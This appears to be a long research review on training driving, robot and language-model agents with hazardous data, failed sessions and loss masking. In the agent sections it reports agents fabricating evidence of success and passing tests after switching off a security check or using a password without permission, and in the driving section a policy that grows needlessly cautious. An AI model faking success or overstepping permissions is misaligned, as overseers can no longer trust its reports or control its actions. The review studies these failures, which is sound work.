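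An agent that gains 1 unit by taking the gap and loses 50 in a crash should take it, since the expected loss is only 0.05. At the inflated crash rate, the expected loss is about 1.5, so the agent waits.

Importance weights also become unreliable in long, crowded scenes. A scene's weight is the product of one ratio for each choice by each road user. If each choice multiplies the average squared weight by 1.1, then after 100 choices the average is 1.1^100, or about 13,800, and a million weighted scenes give an estimate only about as precise as 70 ordinary ones would. Liu and Feng say this is why many methods can test only short scenes with few moving objects.

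### Training other cars to be dangerous

In 2023, Feng and colleagues used dense reinforcement learning to train the cars around a self-driving car to make dangerous manoeuvres. The method learns only from safety-critical moments. Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, describes a setup in which the test car is real and the surrounding traffic is virtual. University of Michigan Engineering (2023) reported that the approach made testing thousands of times faster.

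The result shows how a developer can produce dangerous situations efficiently, but the purpose was to test cars, so it doesn't show that a driving agent learns better from concentrated danger. A later test at the same facility, in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), estimated that the open driving software Autoware Universe would crash about once every 330 miles. Several crashes happened because the car kept going when it had the right of way but other cars did not yield, a fault that recordings of considerate drivers would rarely reveal.

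The Michigan researchers have since moved from testing to training. *Self-driving cars* (2026), University of Michigan Engineering's summary of a study in *Nature Communications*, reports that training on both crashes and near misses improved a vehicle's safety performance by 90%. Near misses occurred about 1,000 times as often as crashes in the simulations, so they provide far more examples. The summary does not define the 90% figure or give results for training on crashes alone, so it is hard to tell how much the near misses contributed.

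There is a good reason to expect near misses to help, however. Many reinforcement learning methods make several attempts at the same situation and reinforce the ones that did better than average. If every attempt crashes, or none does, there is nothing to compare. When each attempt crashes with probability q, the chance that a group of eight contains both outcomes is

1 − q^8 − (1 − q)^8.

This is 99% when q is one half, 34% when q is 5%, and under 1% when q is one in 1,000 or 999 in 1,000. The most useful situations are therefore those that the agent sometimes survives. In their 2022 version, Liu and Feng make the related point that a set of critical examples needs both crashes and near misses, because the agent has to learn from rewards as well as penalties.

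*Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) trains the driving agent and a rival car together, and rewards the rival for producing near misses. The rival became more aggressive as training went on, so the situations stayed close to the limit of what the driving agent could handle. A rival trained only to cause collisions could create situations that no driver could survive.

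### Perturbing recorded drives

*ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018), from the self-driving car company Waymo, was an influential early example of adding hazards to imitation learning. It trained a network to copy expert drivers from about 60 days of continuous driving. The network received an overhead map of the scene, with other road users drawn as boxes, and predicted the car's next positions. Even with this much data, the policy learned by copying sometimes hit a parked car or got stuck behind it.

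Bansal and colleagues created new examples by altering the recorded paths. They kept the start and end of a path, moved its midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction, turned the car there by up to 60 degrees, and fitted a smooth curve through the three points. Some of the new paths hit other cars or left the road. They kept these because the recordings contained no real collisions, but discarded paths that curved too sharply to drive. In training, each altered example counted a tenth as much as a real one, to keep the policy from learning to swerve.

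They also added penalties. The collision penalty for each predicted position was

(1 / WH) · Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y),

where the map is W by H pixels, B is the probability that the network's own car covers a pixel, and Obj is 1 where the pixel contains another road user and 0 elsewhere. Another penalty did the same for areas off the road. On the original recordings, the collision penalty soon stops working. A network that has learned to copy careful drivers predicts positions clear of other cars, so the penalty falls to almost zero and teaches it nothing more. The altered paths keep the penalty active.

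However, training still rewarded the network for copying the altered paths, including the collisions. To fix this, Bansal and colleagues tried halving the weight on copying throughout, and separately tried turning off the copying reward for a random half of the examples, leaving only the penalties. They compared five versions in simulation, with 20 variations of each situation.

| Version | Recovered from a bad starting position | Collided with a parked car |
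|---|---|---|
| Copying only | 0% | About half |
| With altered paths | 50% | About half |
| With altered paths and penalties | 50% | About half |
| The same, with half the weight on copying | 100% | About half |
| The same, with copying switched off for half the examples | 100% | 10% |

The altered paths let the network recover, but they did not prevent collisions until training also stopped rewarding it for copying bad examples. Adding hazardous data to plain imitation may therefore achieve little. With only 20 variations per situation, small differences are not meaningful, but the difference between 50% and 10% is probably real.

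The final version sometimes drove too boldly. In two tests with a slow car ahead, it tried to pass and grazed the left edge of the road, while the version with half the weight on copying did better. The final version also predicted the experts' recorded paths less accurately than the version that only copied, although it drove far better when its own actions determined what happened next. A test that only compares an agent with recorded experts could therefore miss the harm done by removing hazards, or even make it look like an improvement.

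### Pushing robots off balance

Developers of walking robots often do something similar in simulation, where a fall damages nothing. They push the simulated robot at random moments, change the friction of the floor or make the ground uneven, and the policy has to keep the robot upright.

A simple model of balance shows which pushes are worth including. Treat the robot as a weight at height h on a light leg. If a push gives the weight a sideways speed v, the robot can come to rest over its foot by stepping in the direction of the push to a distance of

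d = v · √(h / g),

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. For a robot whose weight is half a metre up, a push of 1 metre per second calls for a step of about 23 centimetres. If the leg can reach 30 centimetres, one step can absorb a push of up to about 1.3 metres per second. Much weaker pushes need no step and teach the robot little about stepping. Much stronger ones end in a fall unless the robot takes several steps. As with near misses on the road, the most informative episodes lie close to the limit, where some attempts succeed and others fail. A filter that removed every fall would leave successes on both sides of the line between safe and unsafe steps only by chance, and the robot would have no record of which steps were too short.

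The comparison in *ChauffeurNet* is a close parallel, because the version without disturbances never recovered. Teng and colleagues' repairs for robot arms also worked only after they added random noise to the movements. In both cases the benefit appeared when something went wrong, so walking on a flat floor with no pushes would be a poor test of disturbance training.

### Current models that don't brake

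Developers now build driving models on much larger networks pretrained on general images, text or video, hoping that this broad knowledge will cover rare events. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six recent models. The benchmark inserted a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into real driving scenes, at a point the recorded car reached 0.5 to 2 seconds later. Only the pixels of the object and its shadow changed, so any change in the model's planned path came from the object.

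They then measured how many more plans were safe when the model could see the object. A safe plan keeps the car on the road and avoids at-fault collisions. The table gives the gain, in percentage points, for 3,228 scenes with the object 2 seconds away, which was usually the easiest distance.

| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
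| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

The two Alpamayo models received unfamiliar camera inputs in these scenes. They did better on scenes closer to their training data, but 62% of plans were unsafe even in the best result on those scenes. Some collisions were unavoidable because the object was only half a second away, but excluding these barely changed the results.

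The Alpamayo models write out their reasoning before planning a path. In most scenes with an inserted pedestrian, that reasoning mentioned the pedestrian and included a decision to slow down or stop, but the planned path included too little braking, so recognition wasn't the main problem. With stationary cars, recognition was part of the problem, since Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only a third of cases, and Alpamayo 2 in a quarter.

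Further training on ordinary driving weakened the reaction. Over ReCogDrive's three training stages, its score on a standard driving benchmark rose from 84.1 to 86.5 to 90.8, while its gain with a stationary car 2 seconds away, at speeds below 20 kilometres per hour, fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 to 3.3. The model's design also changed after the first stage, so the first drop may not be due entirely to the training data. SimWAM showed a similar decline between its two stages.

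### Why reinforcement learning had nothing to reinforce

The obvious remedy is to add hazardous scenes to reinforcement learning, which doesn't need anyone to supply the right answer. Theodoridis and colleagues checked whether this could work before trying it. ReCogDrive's reinforcement learning draws a group of candidate paths for each scene, scores them, and makes the better ones more probable. If all the candidates get the same score, the scene doesn't change the model.

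Groups of candidate paths were drawn for 300 hazardous scenes. With eight candidates per group, the number ReCogDrive normally uses, scores differed within 12.7% of groups. With 32 candidates, scores differed within 26.3% of groups, but only 1.3% of groups contained a safe path that training would have made more probable. For stationary cars, all candidates in a group had the same score, whatever the group's size.

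The model almost never planned to brake hard, so there was almost no hard braking to reinforce. If a model brakes in one candidate out of 1,000, a group of 32 includes a braking path only about 3% of the time. The scoring rule also often rewarded plans that drove into the pedestrian, because the simulated car did not follow the plan exactly and either missed the pedestrian or grazed them from the side. Training on those groups would have reinforced unsafe plans.

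So Theodoridis and colleagues supplied the right answer. For each hazardous scene they kept the recorded route but changed the speed, so that the car would stop a metre before the object. The required braking, from starting speed v over a distance s, is

a = v² / (2s),

up to a limit of 8 metres per second squared, about the most that a car can manage on a dry road. A car travelling at 10 metres per second with 9 metres in which to stop has to brake at about 5.6. If it has only 4 metres, it would need 12.5, so the example shows it braking at 8 and hitting the object at a lower speed. The researchers kept these unavoidable collisions in the training data, because slowing down still reduces the harm. An outcome filter would have removed them.

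They fine-tuned an earlier version of ReCogDrive on 11,742 hazardous examples, along with equal numbers of unedited scenes and decoys. The decoys had the same inserted objects to the side of the car's route, so the correct response was to keep driving. Training took only 276 steps and changed only the part of the network that plans the path.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in safe plans with inserted objects | 0.5 points | 41.4 points |
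| Gain in safe plans with animals, which were not in training | 0.1 points | 28.1 points |
| Safe plans in real scenes with a vehicle stopped ahead | 6.8% | 54.2% |
| Ordinary driving score | 86.2 | 86.0 |

This is strong evidence that a modest number of hazardous examples can teach a missing response. The researchers suggest that the model could already tell when its path was blocked and only had to learn to act on it. An agent without that ability, such as a robot policy trained from scratch, would probably need many more examples.

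The real scenes used unedited images and changed only the speed and recent movement given to the model, to guard against the possibility that the model had learned to brake for signs of image editing. But every hazard was something blocking the road ahead, and each test covered a single plan. A real car replans continually, so it might brake a moment later than these tests allowed, or drift into a situation they did not include.

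*RefineDrive* (2026) runs a driving model on its own training scenes, collects the plans that end in a collision or leave the road, trains the model on corrected versions with supervised learning, and then applies reinforcement learning. By then, the model should at least sometimes produce a safe response for the training to reinforce.

### When there is too much danger

Extra hazards can make an agent too cautious. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) trained a policy in simulation to turn left at a junction without signs while keeping as far as possible from other cars. Early in training, the car often came within 10 metres of other traffic. After about 7,000 training steps it no longer did, but it more often ran out of time before completing the turn. When traffic was light, it tended to wait briefly even after it predicted that the way was clear. There were no collisions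 at any point in training, so the extra distance had no measured effect on crashes.

Collision rates alone would not reveal this problem, because a car that stays still hits no one. Researchers also need to measure unfinished trips, progress and braking in harmless scenes. In the ReactBench-AD experiment, progress fell from 80.6 to 79.3, but slightly better collision scores partly offset this, so the overall driving score fell less. On the original scenes, without inserted objects, the retrained model planned to travel at least 20% less distance than before in 0.9% of cases, though some of those slowdowns may have been sensible. The decoys were meant to prevent needless braking, but the experiment had no version trained without them, so we can't tell how much they helped.

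An average can also hide worse performance in ordinary driving. *Building Safer Autonomous Agents by Leveraging Risky Driving Behavior Knowledge* (Rana and Malhi, 2021) trained agents in a simple simulator with and without reckless drivers. Those trained with reckless drivers earned more reward, and their advantage grew as traffic became heavier. But the comparison combined rewards from normal and risky traffic in one number, so a gain in risky traffic could have outweighed a loss in normal traffic. *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes surrounding cars more likely to do dangerous things, such as cutting in suddenly, and reports results for normal and hazardous scenes separately.

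Added hazards can also be unrealistic. If a simulator rewards other cars only for causing collisions, they may ram the agent in ways no human driver would, and the agent may learn to be too cautious in ordinary traffic. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) first trains a model of human driving on recorded traffic, then rewards the dangerous cars both for creating danger and for driving in ways the model rates as natural. Its scenarios were more realistic than those of the methods it was compared with, though a model of normal drivers may underrate the realism of drunk or distracted driving.

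Accident records provide a more independent check on a simulator's realism. *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism* (2023) simulated traffic at a real roundabout and produced 1.25 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, compared with 1.21 in reality. The types and severity of the crashes also resembled those in police reports from 2016 to 2020. Matching one roundabout doesn't show that the simulator is realistic elsewhere, and few places have enough recorded crashes for such a comparison.

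Even training on realistic hazards may fix one weakness and expose another. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, calls this the "seesaw problem," in which a system trained on variations of one fault then shows a different side of it, or a fault nobody had seen before. Developers therefore need to test on kinds of hazard they did not add to the training.

The same paired tests would suit agents that use software. A developer could change one line in a recorded terminal session so that the folder the agent is about to delete holds the only copy of a customer's records, and then check whether the agent stops. A decoy would make a similar change to a folder the agent has no reason to touch. Such edits take less work than inserting a pedestrian into several camera views. The right response is often to ask first, but an agent trained only on sessions that went well may never try this, in which case reinforcement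 learning would have nothing to reinforce here either.

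## Keeping or discarding failed attempts when training language-model agents

Developers who train language models to write code or run commands in a terminal often keep only the successful sessions. The agent then learns how to finish tasks, but it may get little practice with tasks that are going wrong. In *Terminal Agents*, a survey of agents that work mainly by running commands and reading the output, Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) list recovery among the seven abilities these agents need. They also warn that recoverable failures are underrepresented and that keeping only successes can remove material that would help agents learn to diagnose problems.

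Experiments on whether the filter does harm have given conflicting results, partly because they trained agents in different ways and seldom tested recovery.

### From recorded sessions to a trained agent

Training usually starts with a capable model, the teacher, which attempts many tasks while the developer records everything. *ZGCM-1* (2026), which documents an open model for mathematics and web search, describes collecting data this way with Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 as teachers. Each task ran in its own container, a sealed-off copy of a computer system, and the teacher had at most 64 steps. When the teacher submitted its work, a test script ran in the same container, so the recorded outcome did not depend on the teacher's claim to have finished.

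A second model, the student, then learns to predict each of the teacher's actions from everything that came before it. For a session with actions a_1 to a_T, the training loss is

loss = −Σ log π(a_t | task, earlier actions, earlier outputs),

where π is the probability that the student gives to the action. As in any behaviour cloning, training on a failed session makes its mistakes more probable, along with its good steps.

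The simplest remedy is to attempt each task several times and train only on the attempts that pass the tests. Researchers call this rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and *Hindsight Hint Distillation* (2026) describes it as the standard procedure. It takes little effort because the tests already exist and nobody has to read the attempts.

Not every task comes with tests, and developers differ on which sessions to remove. Nvidia's researchers, in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), tried dropping sessions that the teacher had not completed, to keep the student from becoming long-winded. Where tests were available, they also tried keeping only the sessions that passed. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) uses a language model to judge each session on three criteria. The model is instructed that an unfinished session, or one that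 stops honestly at an unresolved obstacle, may still be a useful demonstration. The developers of ZGCM-1 kept intact failed sessions and labelled them by outcome, so that they could build both a full collection and a success-only one from the same recordings.

### Successful sessions that contain mistakes

A success-only filter keeps some mistakes, because an agent can make one, repair it and still pass the tests. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,794 sessions in which seven models attempted 89 terminal tasks through three agent frameworks. A language model drafted notes on each session, and people checked them and settled every label. Of the 610 successful sessions, 71% (about 430) included at least one error from which the agent recovered.

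The 1,184 failed sessions had a median length of 27 steps, and the error that decided the outcome came at a median of step 7. In one session, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a code repository. At step 2, its command to enter the repository's folder failed without printing anything. The agent assumed it was in the right place and built the whole site elsewhere. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work to the repository. If it had checked its location at step 3 and moved to the right folder, the session might have passed, and the filter would then have kept both the mistake and the repair.

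These figures are a good reason to filter out failed sessions when the student learns by imitation. If half of the sessions fail, every session has 27 steps and the decisive error comes at step 7, then 37% of all steps (20 of every 54) come after an error that the agent never corrected. Most of those steps are not worth copying. Only 18% of the failed sessions ended soon after recovery had become impossible. In 24%, the agent spent most of the remaining steps repairing the wrong problem, and 26% included fabricated evidence of success. Successful and failed sessions produced visible error signals about equally often (74% and 72%), but the agent responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful sessions and only 37% of the failed ones, so a student that copied the failures would practise ignoring error signals.

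The filter still biases what the student learns about risk. Acting on an unchecked assumption was the most common cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%. Some unchecked assumptions presumably turn out to be right, and a success-only filter keeps those while discarding most of the wrong ones. This is the same survivorship bias as in the driving data. The filter also makes recovery look easier than it is, since successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps and failed ones 12. A student that has seen only successful recoveries has little evidence about when to stop and report a problem.

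Plain imitation of a session in which the agent repairs a mistake trains the student to make the mistake as well as to fix it, unless the developer masks the loss on the mistaken step.

### Tasks that disappear from the data

Keeping only successful attempts also changes which tasks the student trains on. In *FailForge* (2026), a teacher built on Kimi-K2.6 attempted each of 2,401 software repair tasks five times. It failed every attempt at 832 of them, so a success-only collection left out 35% of the tasks.

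*ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) reports almost the same proportion of unsolved tasks in a different setting. The researchers generated 555 machine learning tasks, each with a simple working program to improve, and GPT-5 made up to 256 attempts at each. On 195 tasks (35%), it never beat the starting program.

Extra attempts help with some of these tasks. If the teacher solves a task with probability p each time, all K attempts fail with probability

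(1 − p)^K.

When developers discard failed attempts, a task that the teacher solves 10% of the time has a 59% chance of dropping out of the training data after 5 attempts and almost no chance after 256. A task that the teacher cannot solve drops out no matter how many attempts it makes. Easy tasks also dominate unless the developer limits how many sessions each task supplies, because a task that the teacher solves 90% of the time contributes nine times as many sessions as one that it solves 10% of the time.

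An agent may later be weak at the kinds of tasks that filtering removed. In *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to improve small language models by choosing data and running further training. The practice tasks included many hard mathematics problems, but attempts at these rarely produced a measurable gain, so the filter removed them. The finished agent scored 0 at improving models on AIME 2025, a hard mathematics competition, which Gao and colleagues attribute to the missing examples. However, their agent trained with only an outcome filter scored 4.1, so the filter is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

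### Experiments that compared filters

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on all sessions, on sessions that scored well relative to other attempts at the same task, and on sessions that beat the starting program. In the main experiment, the filters cut about 34,000 sessions to 17,000. The researchers report that success-only selection worked best.

The results for single tasks are more mixed. Success-only training beat unfiltered training on 9 of 13 tasks, including image recognition, house price prediction and judging whether one sentence follows from another. Unfiltered training did better on two strategy games, the video game Breakout and a control problem called Mountain Car. If the two methods were equally good, success-only training would still win at least 9 of 13 tasks about 13% of the time. Scores on some tasks also vary a lot from run to run. One trained model averaged 30 on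 Breakout over three runs, with a standard deviation of 18.

Gao and colleagues used separate filters for behaviour and outcome. The behaviour filter removed sessions with bad habits, such as repeatedly changing the training recipe without looking at the model's errors. The outcome filter removed sessions whose final model was no better than the one the agent started with. They trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model with 35 billion parameters, and tested it on 12 combinations of a small model and a benchmark. A score of 0 means the agent failed to improve the small model, and 100 means the small model matched its official instruction-tuned version.

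*Terminal-Universe* (2026) examined whether discarding sessions that failed the tests was worth the loss of data. It compared keeping and discarding these sessions on two sets of terminal tasks, one in a single workspace and a harder one that spanned several.

| Study and task | Training sessions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ML-AutoResearch, improving machine learning programs | All | Better on 4 of 13 tasks |
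| ML-AutoResearch, same tasks | Successes only | Better on 9 of 13 tasks |
| RSI-Dojo, improving small language models | None (original model) | 5.8 |
| RSI-Dojo, same tasks | Outcome filter only | 26.1, improved 8 of 12 models |
| RSI-Dojo, same tasks | Behaviour filter only | 30.7, improved 7 of 12 models |
| RSI-Dojo, same tasks | Both filters (324 sessions) | 53.3, improved 9 of 12 models |
| Terminal-Universe, one workspace | All 35,100 | 56.0 |
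| Terminal-Universe, one workspace | 25,400 successes | 56.4 |
| Terminal-Universe, several workspaces | All 7,100 | 53.2 |
| Terminal-Universe, several workspaces | 3,500 successes | 55.4 |

The gap between Gao and colleagues' two single filters means little, because one model going from 0 to 100 would move the average by 8.3 points. Using both filters gave a larger gain, 22.6 points over the behaviour filter alone, but more than half of it comes from one benchmark, which tests calling software functions. Gao and colleagues did not report the sizes of the two single-filter collections or a version trained on all sessions, so their experiment can't show whether either filter was better than none.

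A passing result does not guarantee good conduct. The agent trained on data filtered only by outcome never completed a training run in 2 of the 12 tests, while the agent trained on data filtered only by behaviour completed at least one in every test. Some sessions in the outcome-filtered data had improved a model despite poor habits, and the agent trained on them probably picked up those habits.

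Terminal-Universe gives the clearest evidence that failed sessions mattered little. On the single-workspace tasks, removing them cut more than a quarter of the sessions and left the score almost unchanged. On the harder tasks, it cut half of the sessions and raised the score by 2.2 points, about the same as the reported uncertainty (2.1 and 2.7 points). Failures in this data did not help, and they may have done harm on the harder tasks.

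Guiding the teachers can also improve a collection. Gao and colleagues gave theirs extra guidance aimed at the most common bad habits. In samples of 100 sessions, the share that passed the filters rose from 42% to 56%, so they discarded less.

### Relabelling a failure as a success at another task

*AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) adapts hindsight experience replay, a reinforcement learning method from 2017. It keeps the agent's actions from a failed session and rewrites the request to match them. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a supplier below a certain price, and the agent carefully compares seven suppliers but picks one that is slightly too expensive. The session fails at the original task, but it is a good example of comparing seven suppliers.

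The method first sorts failed sessions by type and discards those with major errors, such as contradictory reasoning, invented observations or catastrophic misuse of a tool. A language model then lists what the agent achieved in each remaining session and writes a request that the session would satisfy. A second model checks that the request and session match. Human reviewers judged 97.1% of the new requests valid in a sample of accepted web sessions.

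Ding collected 3,000 failed and 500 successful WebArena sessions from GPT-3.5-turbo, a deliberately weak teacher. WebArena is a set of tasks on realistic websites. Ding then trained Qwen2.5-7B in several ways and tested it on 200 tasks not in the training set.

| Training data | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 8.2% |
| Failures, unchanged | 13.9% |
| Failures, each marked as a failed attempt | 14.5% |
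| Successes only | 17.8% |
| Successes and failures with random new requests | 20.4% |
| Successes and relabelled failures | 26.5% |

Training on unchanged failures was better than no training, but the student learned more from 500 successes than from 3,000 failures. Adding the relabelled failures improved the success-only result by 8.7 points. Ding found gains of 7.6 to 11.4 points across four models and two benchmarks, which is fairly strong evidence that these failures contained something useful.

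Training on failed sessions paired with random requests still beat success-only training by 2.6 points, so not all of the gain comes from matching requests to sessions. Another 2.5 points of the full method's gain came from an extra stage of preference training, which teaches the model that a session fits its new request better than its old one. In a version of the method with a single judge, unfinished sessions gave a gain of 11.0 points, while sessions ruined by tool errors gave only 2.0.

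For hazards, the discarded sessions matter most. An agent that deleted the wrong database has misused a tool catastrophically, so Ding's first step would probably discard the session. If the session were kept, the new request might be to delete that database. The student would then learn how to delete a database, but not that the deletion was a mistake.

### Why random mistakes teach so little

Failed sessions also differ in how sensibly the agent behaved. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* using Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They recorded Qwen2.5-1.5B playing and replaced its descriptions of the current and next positions with the true ones. They then trained the model on the corrected sessions, so that it would learn how the game responds to moves, before applying ordinary reinforcement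 learning.

The comparison data were sessions of random moves, each with the same stock sentence in place of a plan. After five passes through the data and the same reinforcement learning, the agent trained on its own sessions solved 59.8% of puzzles, and the one trained on random moves solved 20.2%. An agent that skipped the recorded sessions and went straight to reinforcement learning, with the same extra position information, solved 52.7%, so training on the random data made the agent considerably worse.

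Random moves probably produce positions that a player trying to solve the puzzle would seldom reach. The student also learned to output the recorded moves, so some of the damage may come from copying random actions. Chen and colleagues ran each version once, on small models.

The sessions that proved useful for training were presumably mostly failures, because the model solved only 16.3% of puzzles before training and Chen and colleagues describe no selection by outcome. The corrected positions were essential, since the final score was 39.2% when the model trained on its own mistaken descriptions instead. DAgger similarly corrects a learner's own sessions.

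### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from the training method. In the experiments above, adding raw failures to imitation data rarely helped, but methods that use failures differently do better. In *FC-SWE* (2026), an agent that fails to repair a software fault gets a second attempt during reinforcement learning and can still see its failed repair and the test feedback. To isolate the effect of seeing them, the researchers trained another version whose second attempt started afresh from the original task.

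| Measure | Failure kept in view | Fresh second attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Solved on the first attempt | 41.7% | 40.4% |
| Solved within two attempts | 52.8% | 47.9% |
| Recovery after a failed first attempt | 19.0% | 12.6% |

The last row is the share of first-attempt failures that the agent solved on its second try, or for the first version

(52.8 − 41.7) / (100 − 41.7) = 19.0%.

Practising from a failure improved recovery by half but barely changed first-attempt success. The researchers had to reward the two attempts separately. When they rewarded a failed first attempt because the second succeeded, the success rate dropped partway through training before rising again.

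Labels don't always separate failures from successes well enough. Labeling failed web sessions improved Ding's agent by less than a point, although labels worked for the robots that folded laundry. The robot labels rated each action, while Ding's control marked a whole session as failed, including the steps that were fine.

The quality of the teacher model also matters. A capable teacher's failed session may be sound apart from one wrong assumption, while a weak teacher's may be flawed throughout. When Cai and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with the weaker Qwen3-32B as teacher, their filters rejected about 65% of the sessions instead of half. The 8-billion-parameter student then gained 3.0% on their main benchmark, compared with 9.1% when trained on GPT-5's sessions. The weaker teacher also supplied far fewer sessions, about 2,100 after filtering, so quality may not explain the whole difference.

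Most of these studies tested only whether the agent completed its task. Task completion measures ordinary recovery indirectly, since most successful sessions include a repair. It would miss a loss like the one in FC-SWE, where testing only first attempts would have shown a difference of 1.3 points. Bin and colleagues find that, more widely, most evaluations emphasise the final outcome and cover recovery unevenly.

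Some evidence suggests that success-only data teaches recovery. Cai and colleagues found that untrained models often got stuck repeating edits that didn't work, and that models trained on filtered sessions escaped these loops. They did not compare them on this behavior with models trained on unfiltered sessions. Their limit on session length may also have removed recoveries, because about 35% of the raw sessions were too long, and long sessions probably contain more mistakes and repairs.

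Judging whether an attempt has failed is a separate ability, and learning it seems to require examples of failure. An agent that can't tell when its own work has failed has no reason to repair it. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trained a model to tell successful coding sessions from failed ones and tested it on more than 43,000 sessions. The original model almost never recognised a failure. Supervised training on labelled sessions brought its accuracy to 66%, and reinforcement learning raised it to 78%, though the final model still caught only 64% of the failures.

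### Reckless successes and cautious failures

In these studies, failure mostly means failing a test rather than causing harm, and test results are a poor guide to whether a session was dangerous. Terminal-Bench, the benchmark behind the sessions that Zhao and colleagues studied, checks only the final state of the system. A success-only filter that relied on such a test would keep a session in which the agent switched off a security check, or used a password without permission, as long as the final files were correct.

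The same filter would discard a session in which the agent noticed that a command would erase the only copy of some records and stopped to ask the user, because the unfinished task would fail the tests. Filtering by outcome could therefore make an agent more reckless, even though it removes most visible accidents. A reviewer that judges conduct could correct this if its criteria covered permission and side effects and allowed the agent to stop and honestly report that the task was unfinished.

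## Using hazardous data without teaching the model to reproduce it

Developers can keep harmful material in the training data and change how the model trains on it. They can switch off the training signal on the harmful parts, label them, rewrite them, or hold them back until later in training. Researchers have tried all four methods, mostly on small language models. The results apply to agents only by analogy, because an agent's trajectory contains actions and consequences as well as text.

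### Masking the loss on harmful words

In next-word prediction, a model trains to predict each token and then uses it as context for predicting the tokens that follow. Only the prediction teaches the model to write the token. Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, keep the context and change the prediction. In their method, SLUNG (Selective Loss to Understand but Not Generate), a classifier labels each token as high-risk (l = 1) or low-risk (l = 0), and the model trains to minimise

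loss = −Σ [ l_i · f(x_i) + (1 − l_i) · log p(x_i) ],

where p(x_i) is the probability that the model gives to token x_i after reading everything before it, and f replaces the usual objective on high-risk tokens.

In the masked version, f is 0, so high-risk tokens add nothing to the loss. In the unlikelihood version, f is log(1 − p(x_i)), which penalises the model for making the token probable. For example, if the model gives an insult a probability of 0.2, ordinary training assigns a loss of 1.61 and makes the insult more probable. Masking assigns no loss, while unlikelihood training assigns a loss of 0.22 and makes the insult less probable.

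In both versions the insult stays in the input. If the next comment in the thread objects to the insult, the model has to predict that objection, and it can predict it better if its activations represent the earlier comment as abusive. The method therefore relies on harmless text whose content depends on the harmful text before it, so a masked page that is abusive from start to finish would teach the model almost nothing.

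Wang and colleagues tested the method on OLMo 1B, whose developers had heavily filtered its training text for toxicity. They repeated the last 1,020 steps of its pretraining, about 4 billion tokens, but replaced some of the documents with Reddit documents that had failed the toxicity filter. The Reddit documents made up about 212 million tokens, or 5% of the total. The sentence classifier rated 34 million of these tokens as definitely toxic, 81 million as possibly toxic and 97 million as not toxic.

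The masked version ignored the loss on both toxic groups. The unlikelihood version penalised only the definitely toxic tokens, because penalising the possibly toxic ones slightly damaged the model. The researchers compared these with the original model, a version trained only on the harmless Reddit sentences, and a version trained normally on all of the Reddit text. They ran each new version three times. To measure recognition, they trained a probe on each model's final-layer activations to tell toxic comments from harmless ones. They also scored the toxicity of each model's continuations of 2,000 prompts.

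Training on harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so familiarity with Reddit's writing style can't explain the gains. Ordinary training on all the Reddit text made the output much more toxic. Both versions of SLUNG recognised toxicity better than the ordinarily trained model and produced much less toxic text. The original model was still the least toxic, but it was the worst at recognising toxicity. Both versions kept their advantage after instruction training.

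A model trained with masking may recognise abuse better even though it doesn't practise producing it. One possible reason is that masking uses the activations at an abusive word only to predict the harmless text that comes later, while ordinary training also uses them to predict the next abusive word.

Masking does not block toxic output completely. In a smaller test with one run per setting, Wang and colleagues increased the toxic Reddit text from 20 million to 320 million tokens. With masking, recognition improved steadily. Toxic output also rose, though much less than with ordinary training.

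Unlikelihood training made the model slightly worse at predicting harmless Reddit text, but masking did not. On unseen examples of such text, perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better) was 17.1 for the masked model, 17.4 for the ordinarily trained model and 17.9 for the unlikelihood model. On other text, the three were practically equal. Penalising abuse seems to have also lowered the probability the model gave to ordinary language from the same forum. Penalising every command in recorded break-ins might likewise make an agent worse at routine system administration, which uses many of the same commands.

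### When masking removes knowledge

Rathi and Radford used the same kind of masking for the opposite purpose, to make models bad at medicine. They mainly measured how much medical knowledge a model retained, while Wang and colleagues measured whether a model could detect toxic text and whether it wrote any.

The studies mostly agree on detection where they overlap, since Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still pick out medical tokens. But Wang and colleagues found that masking improved recognition compared with ordinary training, while Rathi and Radford found that it made recognition slightly worse. The studies covered different subjects, and Wang and colleagues masked only a small part of the last stage of pretraining, while Rathi and Radford masked from the beginning. Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models were also poor at telling two medical subjects apart. Wang and colleagues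 did not run a comparable test, such as whether their models could tell one kind of abuse from another.

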